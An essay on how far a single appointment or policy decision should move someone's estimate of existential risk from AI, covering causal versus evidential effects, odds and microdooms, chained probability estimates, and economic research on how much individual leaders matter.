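# How far one appointment or policy decision should move an estimate of existential risk

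## What it means for one decision to change a risk estimate

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about such risks often estimate their probability. In arguments about artificial intelligence, P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, usually one caused by AI. When a government appoints an official or adopts a policy, some people announce that their P(doom) has changed, sometimes by several percentage points. Whether one piece of news can justify a change that large depends on details they usually leave out.

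In 2023, a forum user who was about to join the UK government's AI safety institute wrote that their P(doom) had gone down slightly, from around 30% to around 25%. The main reason was that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that March, had prompted governments to take AI seriously in a way the user had not predicted. The 30% is a prior, the probability someone holds before a piece of news, and the 25% is a posterior, the probability they hold after it.

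The user credited no particular law or official, only a general change in how governments were behaving. Other documented revisions are similar. A second forum user went from 85% to 70% at about that time, citing several reasons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had gone public with their worries, an open letter on AI risk had been received better than expected, the big AI companies were asking for regulation, and some technical research had gone well. The forum post *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a fall from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years and lists eleven considerations, of which five point to less risk, three point to more, and three have an unclear effect. A commenter replied that it was not clear why these should add up to a fall of that size.

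No forecaster seems to have published a risk estimate that changed because of one named appointment. None has turned up for Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, or for Jay Clayton. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Clayton's appointment as White House AI czar in October 2026. The best-documented shifts follow clusters of events, which is a reason for some suspicion of large shifts attributed to one appointment. If governments starting to take AI seriously moved a surprised person's estimate by about five points, then five points for a single official is a large claim.

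### Cause, evidence and announcement

"This appointment lowered my P(doom)" can mean quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Saying that an appointment lowers a risk estimate can mean that the official will make the world safer. This is a claim about the decision's causal effect, which is the difference between the risk with the decision and the risk without it. If the person who would otherwise have got the job would have done the same things, the effect is zero, however good those things are.

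A decision can also change a risk estimate by revealing facts that were already true. The change in the forecast that this justifies is the evidential effect. For example, a president who picks a safety researcher for a senior post may have been worried about AI for months, and the choice lets everybody else see it. *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, an essay about the danger posed by Donald Trump's election, compares this to tracking asteroids. Astronomers now know the paths of most of the biggest ones, which has brought the perceived risk of an impact closer to the real risk without changing any asteroid's course. The comparison illustrates only the evidential effect of an election or appointment, because the person chosen then goes on to do things that can also change the real risk.

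The third quantity is the reported shift, the change the forecaster announces, and it need not equal the sum of the other two. The 2026 essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives an unusually open account of one such shift, a rise of about 14 points from the 3.38% its writer had published a year earlier. Each year, the writer gave probabilities to eleven reasons why doom might not happen and multiplied them. This "inside view" came to 37.5% in the first year and 42.22% in the second. In the first year, the writer then cut the result by more than a factor of ten because of the long history of failed doomsday predictions, the low estimates of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the apparent calm of industry and government insiders. In the second year, the writer decided that most of this discount had been a mistake, and instead gave 60% weight to the superforecasters'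 0.88% and 40% to the inside view.

Most of the rise therefore came from a change of method, as the essay acknowledges. Under the old discount, the new inside view would have moved the headline figure from 3.38% to only about 4%. Attributing the whole 14-point rise to that year's events would overstate their effect about twentyfold.

### Stating the claim

Before anyone can judge a reported shift, the forecaster has to say what the probability is a probability of. Christiano's published guesses show how much hangs on that. In 2023 he listed several, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into diagrams:

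- 22% for an AI takeover. AI systems that humans build account for 15 points of this, and later systems that those AIs build account for 7.
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years. Here he added the 22 points of takeover, the 9 points of death from other causes, and 15 more for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

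People use "P(doom)" to mean any of these. An official whose only job was to prevent AI takeover could affect at most 22 of the 46 percentage points.

Press reports gave two more figures for Christiano. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* cited a podcast remark in which he gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. When he was appointed to his government post, Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reported that he had predicted a 50% chance of "doom". That figure is close to his 46% estimate for a ruined future and far from his 20% estimate for mass death. A reader who took the two reports as successive estimates of the same risk would see a 30-point rise, though Christiano may not have changed his mind.

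A forecaster can also change their own definition of doom. One user of the prediction site Manifold created a question called *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* that originally defined doom as human extinction. In January 2024, the user changed the test to whether humans, or other beings who come after them, get "long fun lives". A future in which humanity dies out and is replaced by happy successors counts as doom under the original definition but not the new one. The edit could therefore have lowered the user's P(doom) without any change in their beliefs about the world.

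The time limit in a risk estimate matters as much as the outcome. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, but Coxon had talked about the end of the decade, which is a much shorter window. GZERO Media reported Hubinger's figure as around 10%, though he had given only a lower bound. Nobody can measure a later shift from a lower bound. If Hubinger says 15% next year, his estimate may or may not have changed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) grouped odds of 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher" as chances of AI catastrophe.

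Two people can disagree greatly about the chance of doom but agree about the next few decades. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. One listener who thought those two figures were hard to reconcile gave 60% and 10%. Their estimates differ by a factor of five for doom but hardly at all for extinction by 2050, so a policy that mattered only before 2050 could affect roughly the same amount of risk under either forecast.

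A forecast can also change as time passes, even without any news. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is the same every year. Then 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and about 23% over twenty-five years. A forecaster who says 10% by September 2036 should, if nothing has happened, be down to about 9% by September 2027. This one-point drop comes only from the passage of time, which is a good reason to ask for the dates of the "before" and "after" figures and to keep them close together.

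Risk estimates are also noisy. Christiano has said that he might give perhaps 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, mostly without new evidence, and he asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure. A five-point difference between two of his answers, taken a month apart, would mean very little. It would be more informative to ask him in one sitting for his current probability and the probability he would give had the appointment gone the other way, because his mood that day would affect both answers.

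That second figure depends on what would have happened without the decision. For an appointment, this baseline is normally the person who would otherwise have got the job, though it could be an acting official or a vacancy. The choice of baseline can determine whether the appointment appears to raise or lower the risk, since a mediocre official may be better than a vacancy but worse than the runner-up. Loosely defined baselines are worse. Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at 15% all things considered, and at about 50% if there were no effort to avoid it. If the absence of effort continued indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. But he added that "no effort" did not seem to be a fully coherent counterfactual. It is hard to separate a firm's ordinary caution from a safety policy. Praising an appointment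 "compared with doing nothing" has the same problem.

### Measuring the size of a shift

A fall of five percentage points is an absolute change, so the share of the risk it removes depends on where the estimate started. A fall from 10% to 5% halves the risk, while a fall from 50% to 45% cuts it by a tenth.

Odds give another comparison. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1:9 and 50% is odds of 1:1. They are useful because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is a plain multiplication when written in odds:

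posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To lower a risk estimate from 10% to 5%, a forecaster must think the news is about 2.1 times as probable in a world headed for survival as in one headed for catastrophe. Going from 50% to 45% requires a ratio of about 1.2. The table shows the same calculation for the revisions reported above.

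| Revision | Fall in points | Share of the original risk removed | Odds before and after | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% (illustrative) | 5 | 50% | 1:9 to 1:19 | 2.1 |
| 50% to 45% (illustrative) | 5 | 10% | 1:1 to 9:11 | 1.2 |
| 30% to 25% (forum user, 2023) | 5 | 17% | 3:7 to 1:3 | 1.3 |
| 85% to 70% (second forum user) | 15 | 18% | 17:3 to 7:3 | 2.4 |
| 5% to 1% (*My AI vibes are shifting*) | 4 | 80% | 1:19 to 1:99 | 5.2 |

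The last row is the smallest revision in points and by far the largest in odds. The person who made it wrote the post in about half an hour and called the figures a matter of vibes, yet the revision implies much stronger evidence than the fifteen-point drop does. This makes the commenter's complaint more plausible, because eleven considerations that point in different directions would have to combine into a likelihood ratio of five.

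Not everybody accepts odds as the natural scale. When the second forum user, whose own estimate was by then 70%, called estimates below 20% very unreasonable, another user answered that 70% and 20% are quite close in log-odds, closer than 90% and 99%. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and equal steps on that scale represent equal amounts of evidence.) A third user objected that this violates common sense, since a 20% risk and a 70% risk have very different implications for what to do. Percentage points are the right unit for a policy's causal effect, because the number of people it can be expected to save depends on them, while odds are better for judging how strong the evidence must have been. If a forecaster reports the probability before and after an update, readers can calculate the change on either scale.

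Whole percentage points are too coarse for measuring small causal effects. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so one basis point equals 100 microdooms. A claim that one official changed the risk by five percentage points is a claim of 500 basis points, or 50,000 microdooms. The smaller units make it easier to see how large such a claim is.

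"This appointment lowers my P(doom) by five points" can now become something a critic could get hold of. With invented figures, a complete version might run:

> On 1 March, before the president had chosen anyone, I put the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2050 at 30%. On 15 March, with A in the job, I put it at 25%, so my odds went from 3:7 to 1:3. If some accident had then put B, the runner-up, in the job instead, I would put it at 26%.

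This forecaster attributes one point of the change to A's causal effect. The other four must come from what the president's choice revealed or from other events in that fortnight. The short version left out this breakdown, and most listeners would have thought the forecaster was crediting A with all five points.

### Whether there is a true number to change

A more basic objection is that these probabilities have no correct value, so it makes no sense to ask whether one has moved by the right amount. One critic argues this in Bayesian terms. In this argument, a probability is canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence comes in. The chance that a given asteroid hits the Earth is canonical, even for a planet that has never suffered an impact, because everyone agrees on the mechanics and every new observation narrows the estimate. With AI, the mechanism itself is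 in dispute. A worldview in which misaligned AI kills everyone and one in which institutions keep AI in check may fit the history of AI about equally well. If so, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and each side stays close to its prior.

The same critic adds that news can push the two camps in opposite directions, so more of it does not bring them together. Something like this happened in 2023, after the second forum user explained the fall from 85% to 70%. Another participant agreed that things were going better than the middle of their own expectations, but thought their P(doom) had probably gone up because some of the very best futures, such as AI progress stalling early or humanity handling the problem with unusual competence, had been ruled out. The critic also objects that no observer could confirm a "permanent" loss at any finite date, since a recovery might always come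 later.

Defenders have replied to parts of this. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* argues that a word with several definitions is usable if the speaker specifies which one applies, and that one-off events can have probabilities. Another participant told the critic that arguments about doom rest on models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that the everyday world provides a lot of evidence about these. The critic replied that this evidence helps only if the rival views predict different data, which seems correct, though limited.

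The objection is strong when applied to the level of a P(doom). If one person says 5% and another says 60%, there may be no way to settle the disagreement that both would accept. The objection is much weaker when applied to a change in someone's estimate. A forecaster who reports a change is making a claim about how their own beliefs fit together, and that claim can be wrong whatever the true level is.

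The user whose estimate fell from 30% to 25% published no breakdown, so the following figures are assumptions. If the user thought the risk was 40% if governments never responded seriously to AI and 10% if they did, an overall estimate of 30% implies a one-in-three chance of a serious response, and 25% implies a one-in-two chance. This doubles the odds of a serious response, which is a substantial update, though the events of 2023 might well have supported it for somebody who had expected governments to do little.

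Suppose the user thought that governments mattered less, with the risk at 32% without a serious response and 22% with one. The same five-point fall would then require the chance of a serious response to go from 20% to 70%, which multiplies its odds by more than nine. If a serious response lowered the risk by less than five points, no news about how likely governments are to respond could produce the reported shift. The same check works for somebody whose P(doom) is 3% or 90%, and it doesn't require a view on who is right.

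A forecaster who wants to keep the five points can choose the two conditional figures after the news to justify them, so the check is of little use unless those figures were recorded beforehand. The critic proposes a similar remedy, in which rival camps agree in advance on an observable step that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether seeing it would raise or lower each camp's estimate. For an appointment, the forecaster would write down, before the official takes office, what the official is expected to do in the first year and what the forecaster will conclude if it does not happen.

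## Estimating how much the decision itself changes the risk

The forecaster who compared A with B, the runner-up, put A's causal effect at one percentage point but did not explain where the point came from. One way to arrive at a figure like that is to break it into steps. An official changes the risk of catastrophe only if a choice that matters comes up, the official's office gets to make it, the official makes it differently from whoever would otherwise have had the job, and the choice then sticks. Written as a product:

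causal effect = P(a consequential choice arises during the tenure) × P(the office decides it) × P(the appointee chooses differently from the baseline alternative) × P(the choice is carried out and lasts) × change in risk if it does

Each probability is conditional on everything to its left having happened. The last factor is the fall in risk, so a positive result means the appointment makes the world safer.

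### Estimating each link

To estimate the chance that a consequential choice arises, a forecaster has to specify the kind of choice, such as whether to order a company to stop training a dangerous system or whether to sign a treaty. The estimate also depends on the length of the tenure. Suppose such a choice has an even chance of arising in the next ten years, with the same chance each year. The chance that it arises within a two-year tenure is then only about 13%. People who expect very capable AI soon will give a much higher figure. In 2024, campaigners for Kamala Harris noted that many people at the leading AI companies expected transformative AI before 2030, which would leave the decisive choices to the next president.

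Many of these choices are made outside government. The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve decisions in powerful organisations, profiled 41 institutions in *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement*. Seven ranked in its top ten both for improving lives over ten years and for reducing existential risk over a hundred. Four were companies: Amazon, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The others were the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, the Executive Office of the US President and the US National Security Council.

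An adviser inside a government may only be able to recommend. A forecaster can count how often the office made similar decisions in the past, but an emergency can change who decides. The US government nationalised the railroads during the First World War, which would have been politically impossible in peacetime, so an office with few powers today might have more in a crisis. It could also have fewer, because a president facing a grave enough emergency may take the decision away from the AI adviser.

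It is easy to overestimate the chance that an appointee will choose differently from the runner-up, who would usually have served the same president with the same staff and briefings. Comparing how the two have handled similar questions helps, and economists and political scientists have also measured how much individual leaders matter. Appointees may have made a real difference to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. An economist who argued for Donald Trump in 2024 traced the programme to a September 2019 report by White House economists on producing vaccines faster, which led to an executive order that month. According to this account, no lobby had asked for it, and the idea came from the convictions of the economists on the staff. If so, different appointees might never have written the report.

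A decision also has to stay in force to affect the risk. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, because Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, as he had promised. Other decisions fail sooner because the people who are supposed to carry them out refuse. The Harris campaigners believed that this had happened to some of Trump's most dangerous ideas in his first term.

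The change in risk is the hardest factor to estimate, and there is hardly any data on it. A forecaster can start from their estimate of how much all efforts combined reduce the risk. Christiano's estimates of the chance of takeover with and without efforts to avoid it, for instance, differ by about 35 percentage points. One choice by one office would normally account for a small part of that difference. It could account for a larger part in worlds where the outcome depends on that choice, since the risk in those worlds may be far above average.

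For a policy, the links are adoption, enforcement, compliance, durability and displacement. Suppose a proposed licence for training the largest AI models would cut risk by 3 percentage points if all goes well. To use invented numbers, the chance is 0.5 that the legislature adopts it, 0.6 that the regulator enforces it, 0.7 that developers comply and 0.5 that it lasts long enough to matter. Multiplying these together gives an expected reduction of about 0.3 points. Once the law has passed, the first factor becomes the chance that the country would not otherwise have adopted something similar.

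Displacement can undo most of this benefit. If 40% of the restricted training moves abroad and is just as dangerous there, the benefit drops to about 0.19 points. If it is twice as dangerous there because the host country has laxer rules, the benefit drops to about 0.06 points. At that doubled risk, the benefit is zero if half of the training moves, and the law makes the world more dangerous if more than half does.

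### Two calculations for an appointee

All the inputs in this table are assumptions. The last column gives one combination that would produce a causal effect of five points.

| Link | Cautious | Generous | Enough for five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consequential choice arises | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The office decides it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The appointee chooses differently | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
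| The choice is carried out and lasts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fall in risk if so | 2 points | 5 points | 12.2 points |
| Causal effect | 0.009 points | 0.42 points | 5 points |
| In microdooms | 90 | 4,200 | 50,000 |

The chance that the appointment makes any difference to the outcome is about 1 in 220 on the cautious inputs and about 1 in 12 on the generous ones. For a five-point effect on the generous inputs, the appointee's choice would have to lower the risk by about 60 percentage points in the cases where it mattered, say from 80% to 20%. On the cautious inputs, it would have to lower the risk by more than 1,000 points, which is impossible.

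The situation in the last column is possible. In the middle of an emergency, the president might give sweeping powers to somebody who wants to halt AI development, after nearly giving them to somebody who had promised to speed it up. A forecaster who thinks this is the case can say so, but most appointments are nothing like it.

A tiny causal effect can still matter a lot. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a change of 90 microdooms, or 0.009 percentage points, changes the expected death toll by 720,000. This is a good reason to care who gets the job, though the change would be too small to notice in anyone's P(doom).

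### Several routes, opposite signs and ranges

Most officials could affect the risk in several ways, so the forecaster builds a separate chain for each and adds the results. Besides making emergency decisions, an AI adviser might hire the staff of a testing agency or start talks on a treaty. If these three routes came to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02 points, the total would be 0.11 points, less any overlap. Routes usually overlap somewhat, because a treaty that prevents dangerous training runs, for example, leaves fewer of them for an emergency order to stop.

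*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that someone who adds up many routes, slightly overestimating each, can make almost anything look likely. People seldom write out the sum. More often they just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. If a forecaster never assigns a route less than 0.05 points, listing ten routes produces at least half a point whatever the official does.

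Some routes raise the risk. The adviser who would stop a reckless company in an emergency might also describe AI as a weapon the country must build first, and so encourage a race. If the emergency route lowers the risk by 0.06 points and the race raises it by 0.04, the appointment lowers the risk by 0.02 points overall. If the emergency route lowers it by only 0.03, the appointment raises the risk by 0.01 points. The sign of a small net effect is therefore much less certain than the existence of the two effects behind it.

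Ranges represent uncertainty better than single values, but multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, exaggerates it, because all five inputs would rarely be at their lowest together. Suppose each pair of inputs in the table gives the ends of a 90% range, the errors are independent, and each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The median effect is then about 0.06 points, with a 90% range of about 0.02 to 0.16, much narrower than the 0.009 to 0.42 produced by multiplying the ends. For the probabilities, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) recommends beta distributions, which cannot go above 1.

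The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because someone who overrates how much governments matter will probably overrate several links at once. In that case, the wider range is closer to the truth.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, accuses people who use chains like this one of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a long list of steps makes a likely event look improbable. One of his examples is the political forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Anyone who gave each stage an even chance would have put Trump's overall chance at under 2%, but he won the nomination.

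jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, sets out the complaint and answers it. According to Yudkowsky, people multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even when they know better, they adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won the early stages moves them less than watching him do it. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the goal. They also dislike extreme probabilities, so a list with enough stages can push any estimate towards zero, and a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding stages.

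The first of these mistakes is easy to make with an appointee. For example, there might be an even chance that the president treats AI as a priority. If the president does, a consequential choice reaches the government with probability 0.5 and the AI office decides it with probability 0.18. If not, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.02. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1, as in the cautious column, and their product is 0.03. But the true chance that both things happen is 0.046, about 50% higher, because both are more likely when the president treats AI as a priority.

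One forum writer thinks this sort of correlation matters more than forgotten routes. Someone who has lost money on three bets against the market this week should hesitate before making a fourth, even if each bet had separate reasoning. Similarly, a sceptic who did not expect the AI office to get the decision, or the appointee to choose differently, should become less sceptical about the remaining links when imagining that both have happened, because whoever predicted those steps may understand the government better.

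In his post, jefftk argues that chains of probabilities work well when people use them properly. Yudkowsky had called jefftk's earlier estimate of the odds that freezing people for later revival would work an egregious example of the fallacy. But a footnote to that estimate said the probabilities were conditional, and jefftk had wanted the answer to come out high. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by splitting the process into steps, and they do better than they would by guessing the total. Two alleged failures are also a very small sample.

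People can also be biased in the other direction. A 1974 passage by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, reproduced on the website Farnam Street, reports that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's criticism because Kahneman's subjects were judging the whole sequence, while Yudkowsky was criticising people who multiply the probabilities of the steps. It is therefore useful for a forecaster assessing an appointee to write down a direct guess at the total before building the chain. If the guess is five points and the chain gives 0.05 points, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the forecaster can look for the link responsible.

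An estimator can guard against the fallacy by keeping the chain short, filling in the links in order, and asking someone who expects the appointment to matter a great deal to fill them in separately. But correcting for the fallacy could not justify a five-point claim here. Raising all four cautious probabilities by half multiplies the answer by about five, to 0.046 points, still more than a hundred times too small. In the generous column, where the fall in risk is five points, a five-point effect would require every probability to be 1. The disagreement would then have to be about how much risk the choice removes, which correcting for the fallacy does not settle.

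### Checking the answer from outside

Another remedy is to start with a total and work down. NunoSempere finds the value of one AI safety researcher too small to picture, and prefers to estimate what the whole field has achieved and divide by the number of researchers. A claim about one official's effect on the risk can then be compared with the results.

The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* divides the total in three ways. It assumes existential risk from AI is above 20% and calls its models extremely naive.

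- If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points, with everyone contributing equally, one more career averts 10 microdooms.
- If a field of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points, with diminishing returns, the next career averts 49.
- If the existing 350 people are already cutting the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good, the average person averts 286 microdooms and the median person 31.

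On the cautious estimate, the appointee would change the risk by 90 microdooms, about as much as three median workers in the last of these models. The generous estimate equals the effect of about 15 average workers, which is believable for a senior official. An effect of five percentage points would equal that of 175 average workers, or half of the field's total assumed effect in that model.

That model is also optimistic. NunoSempere estimates the benefit of the whole AI safety community at between 0.01 and 2 points, so five points would be two and a half times the top of the range. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the benefit could be higher. NunoSempere is also unsure that the community has done more good than harm, since people in it helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its warnings may have persuaded less scrupulous people that AI was worth building.

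One official could still change the risk by more than these totals, because an official with legal powers can do things that no number of researchers can. The totals are also guesses. A commenter on the microdoom post pointed out that much research would have appeared a little later anyway, which would lower the value of each career. But somebody who credits one official with a larger effect than the whole field ought to have a specific power in mind.

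Estimates of the price of reducing risk provide another check. A member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, asked how much the movement should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. The table gives some answers from that thread, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), and some later figures.

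| Source | Dollars per basis point | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked in 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | Comfortable at the lower figure, weakly opposed at the higher; worked back from a project that people had become willing to fund |
| Another answer in the thread | $3.5 billion | 7 billion people, at $5,000 to save each life |
| An Open Philanthropy figure cited there | $20 billion | $200 trillion for saving the world; meant as a conservative bar |
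| NunoSempere, ambitious target | $5.4 million | All the money available ($3–15 billion) spent to remove all the risk (7–30%) |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | The community's assumed benefit, size and salaries |
| NunoSempere, upper limit | $3 billion | 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to take the risk from 100% to zero |

Some of these figures measure what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, and others measure what it costs. NunoSempere thinks that confusing the two has inflated the value people put on projects. Good headphones might be worth $6,000 to somebody who can buy them for $500, but it would be foolish to pay $6,000 for them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses an economic model in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios, even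 if future generations count for nothing. This result is about worth and does not show that a basis point costs that much.

The cost estimates are also very skewed. For AI safety research, the median in NunoSempere's model is about $27 million per basis point and the mean is about $94 billion, because in a few simulated worlds the research achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point is extremely high. Anyone who quotes an average should therefore say whether it is the median or the mean. The person who asked the 2021 question warned in 2022 that the original figures were off the cuff, that the true price was more likely higher than lower, and that too many people might copy the figures.

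With those caveats, suppose that an advocacy group spent $10 million to get an official appointed, and that its campaign had a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome. If the appointment lowered the risk by five percentage points, or 500 basis points, the group would have paid $200,000 per expected basis point. That is 1/27 of the $5.4 million that NunoSempere considers an ambitious target. Such bargains might exist, since few people have looked for them in politics, but a claim that implies one needs better evidence than the announcement of the appointment.

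The Effective Institutions Project's model covers governments directly and starts from an 8% risk, over the next century, of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers. Well-funded efforts to improve all 41 institutions in the model could reduce that risk by up to about 1.2 percentage points, or 15% of the total, and more than 70% of the reduction would come from the top ten. A reader who worked through the model calculated a reduction of about 0.135 points for the Executive Office of the President. For a forecaster who starts at 30%, a five-point fall removes 17% of the risk, which is more than the model's upper estimate for all 41 institutions combined.

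The Effective Institutions Project's analysis took about 250 to 300 hours, and the project asked readers not to take its numbers literally. The analysis estimated the value of improving how institutions make decisions, not the value of changing who runs them. A very good or very bad official could have a larger effect than a reform programme, though probably for fewer years.

### What people claimed for the 2024 election

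A president chooses the AI adviser, can overrule that adviser, and controls much else. If the whole presidency changes existential risk by only a few points, one appointee would seem to change it by less. The 2024 US election offers a way to test this inference, because people on both sides argued that the election mattered for existential risk, and one group gave figures.

That group consisted of volunteers supporting Harris, many from AI safety circles. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, arrived before 2032, they put the probability of an existential catastrophe before that year at 30% if Harris won and 35% if Trump won. They gave less weight to the candidates' stated AI policies than to how each would react to new evidence of danger. In their view, Trump was incompetent and uninterested in detail, had accelerationists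 among his supporters, would damage alliances that an AI crisis might require, and might try to hold on to power. They also expected him to dominate political attention for four years, leaving less for other issues.

The campaigns' stated policies had little to do with human extinction, so they gave little basis for estimating how the election would change that risk. According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024), Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in 2023, but described deepfakes and disinformation as existential problems for the people they target. J. D. Vance, Trump's running mate, named political bias against conservatives as one of the biggest risks of AI.

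The economist who wrote the case for Trump had served on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and reported that the people preparing for a Trump presidency took AGI and its risks seriously. The economist argued that because those risks were still mostly theoretical, a party driven by ideas would respond to them better than a coalition of interest groups, which would shift attention to bias and discrimination. The economist also argued that the United States had to build AGI before China because the first country to do so might gain a decisive advantage. The essay gave no probability of catastrophe under either candidate.

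Readers of the Harris case disagreed even about the direction of some effects. The volunteers thought that Trump might make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. One reader replied that an invasion could reduce AI risk, because it would destroy the main source of advanced chips and slow AI development. Another thought that a more autocratic United States would find it easier to stop AI development, since fewer people would need convincing. The volunteers answered that a power-hungry leader in control of AGI was also a danger. A third reader called the 30% and 35% estimates very shaky and said that, as far as someone who didn't know the subject well could tell, the true order could easily be the reverse.

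Suppose the volunteers were right and there was an even chance of AGI before 2032. If the election made no difference to the risk in the worlds without AGI, choosing Harris over Trump would have lowered the overall risk by 2.5 points. If we also assume that whoever ran AI policy accounted for a tenth of that, their share is 0.25 points, which is between the cautious and generous results of the chain.

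This is a rough guide, not a strict upper bound. The volunteers' figure is a net effect, so if a president's AI policy lowered the risk by six points and their foreign policy raised it by four, the figure would be only two. The two comparisons also have different baselines. The volunteers' figure compares candidates, while a dispute over an appointment compares possible advisers under one president. If both candidates were equally likely to pick a good adviser, the election would not change the risk through that appointment, even if the risk were a full point lower with a good adviser than with a bad one.

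Still, these people were trying to persuade others to drop their work and campaign, so they had little reason to choose a small number. If the odds of AGI are even, a forecaster who credits one adviser with five points is claiming twice the effect they claimed for the entire presidency. That could be right if the election figure combines large effects that offset each other, or if the candidates for adviser differed unusually sharply, and the forecaster should be able to say which.

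## What research finds about how much individual office-holders matter

The two calculations for an appointee used a guess of 0.3 or 0.5 for the chance that the appointee would choose differently from the runner-up. Economists and political scientists have studied a closely related question: how much changes when one office-holder replaces another. Their research is a better starting point than a guess, although most of it is about heads of government, who have far more power than an adviser, and about outcomes such as economic growth.

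### Growth after a leader's death

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader can mislead, because voters tend to keep presidents during booms, and coups are less common when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this problem by looking only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

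Growth is erratic, so two five-year averages will differ even if the same person stays in charge. In a typical country in the sample, chance alone would give these differences a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. Around leaders' deaths, the variance (the standard deviation squared) was 31% higher than expected from chance. Jones and Olken calculate from this that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 points. The same numbers imply that annual growth under a leader and the successor typically differs by about 2 points because of who is in charge. The second figure is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it compares a leader with an actual replacement.

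The average change in economic growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Some countries did much better and others much worse, and neither the dead leader's age nor their time in office predicted which. Who was in charge mattered, but a forecaster could not have used the data to predict whether the next leader would be an improvement.

The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was large among autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them, and did not appear among the 15 whose regimes had parties. In one extreme case, Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash.

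Some of this is disputed. A sudden death can disrupt a country whoever takes over. When Jones and Olken also dropped the two years after each death, the result held for autocrats but weakened for leaders overall. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than others to have one. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office, which is how most people would judge the leader, is nearly useless as a measure of the leader's contribution.

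### Separating leaders from luck

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, use a method that does not depend on leaders' deaths. They fit a statistical model that gives each leader their own average and measure how much of the variation in an outcome it explains. Then they shuffle the order in which the leaders of each country, city or team served, keeping each person's term the same length, and refit the model. If leaders matter, the model should explain more with the real order than with the shuffled ones.

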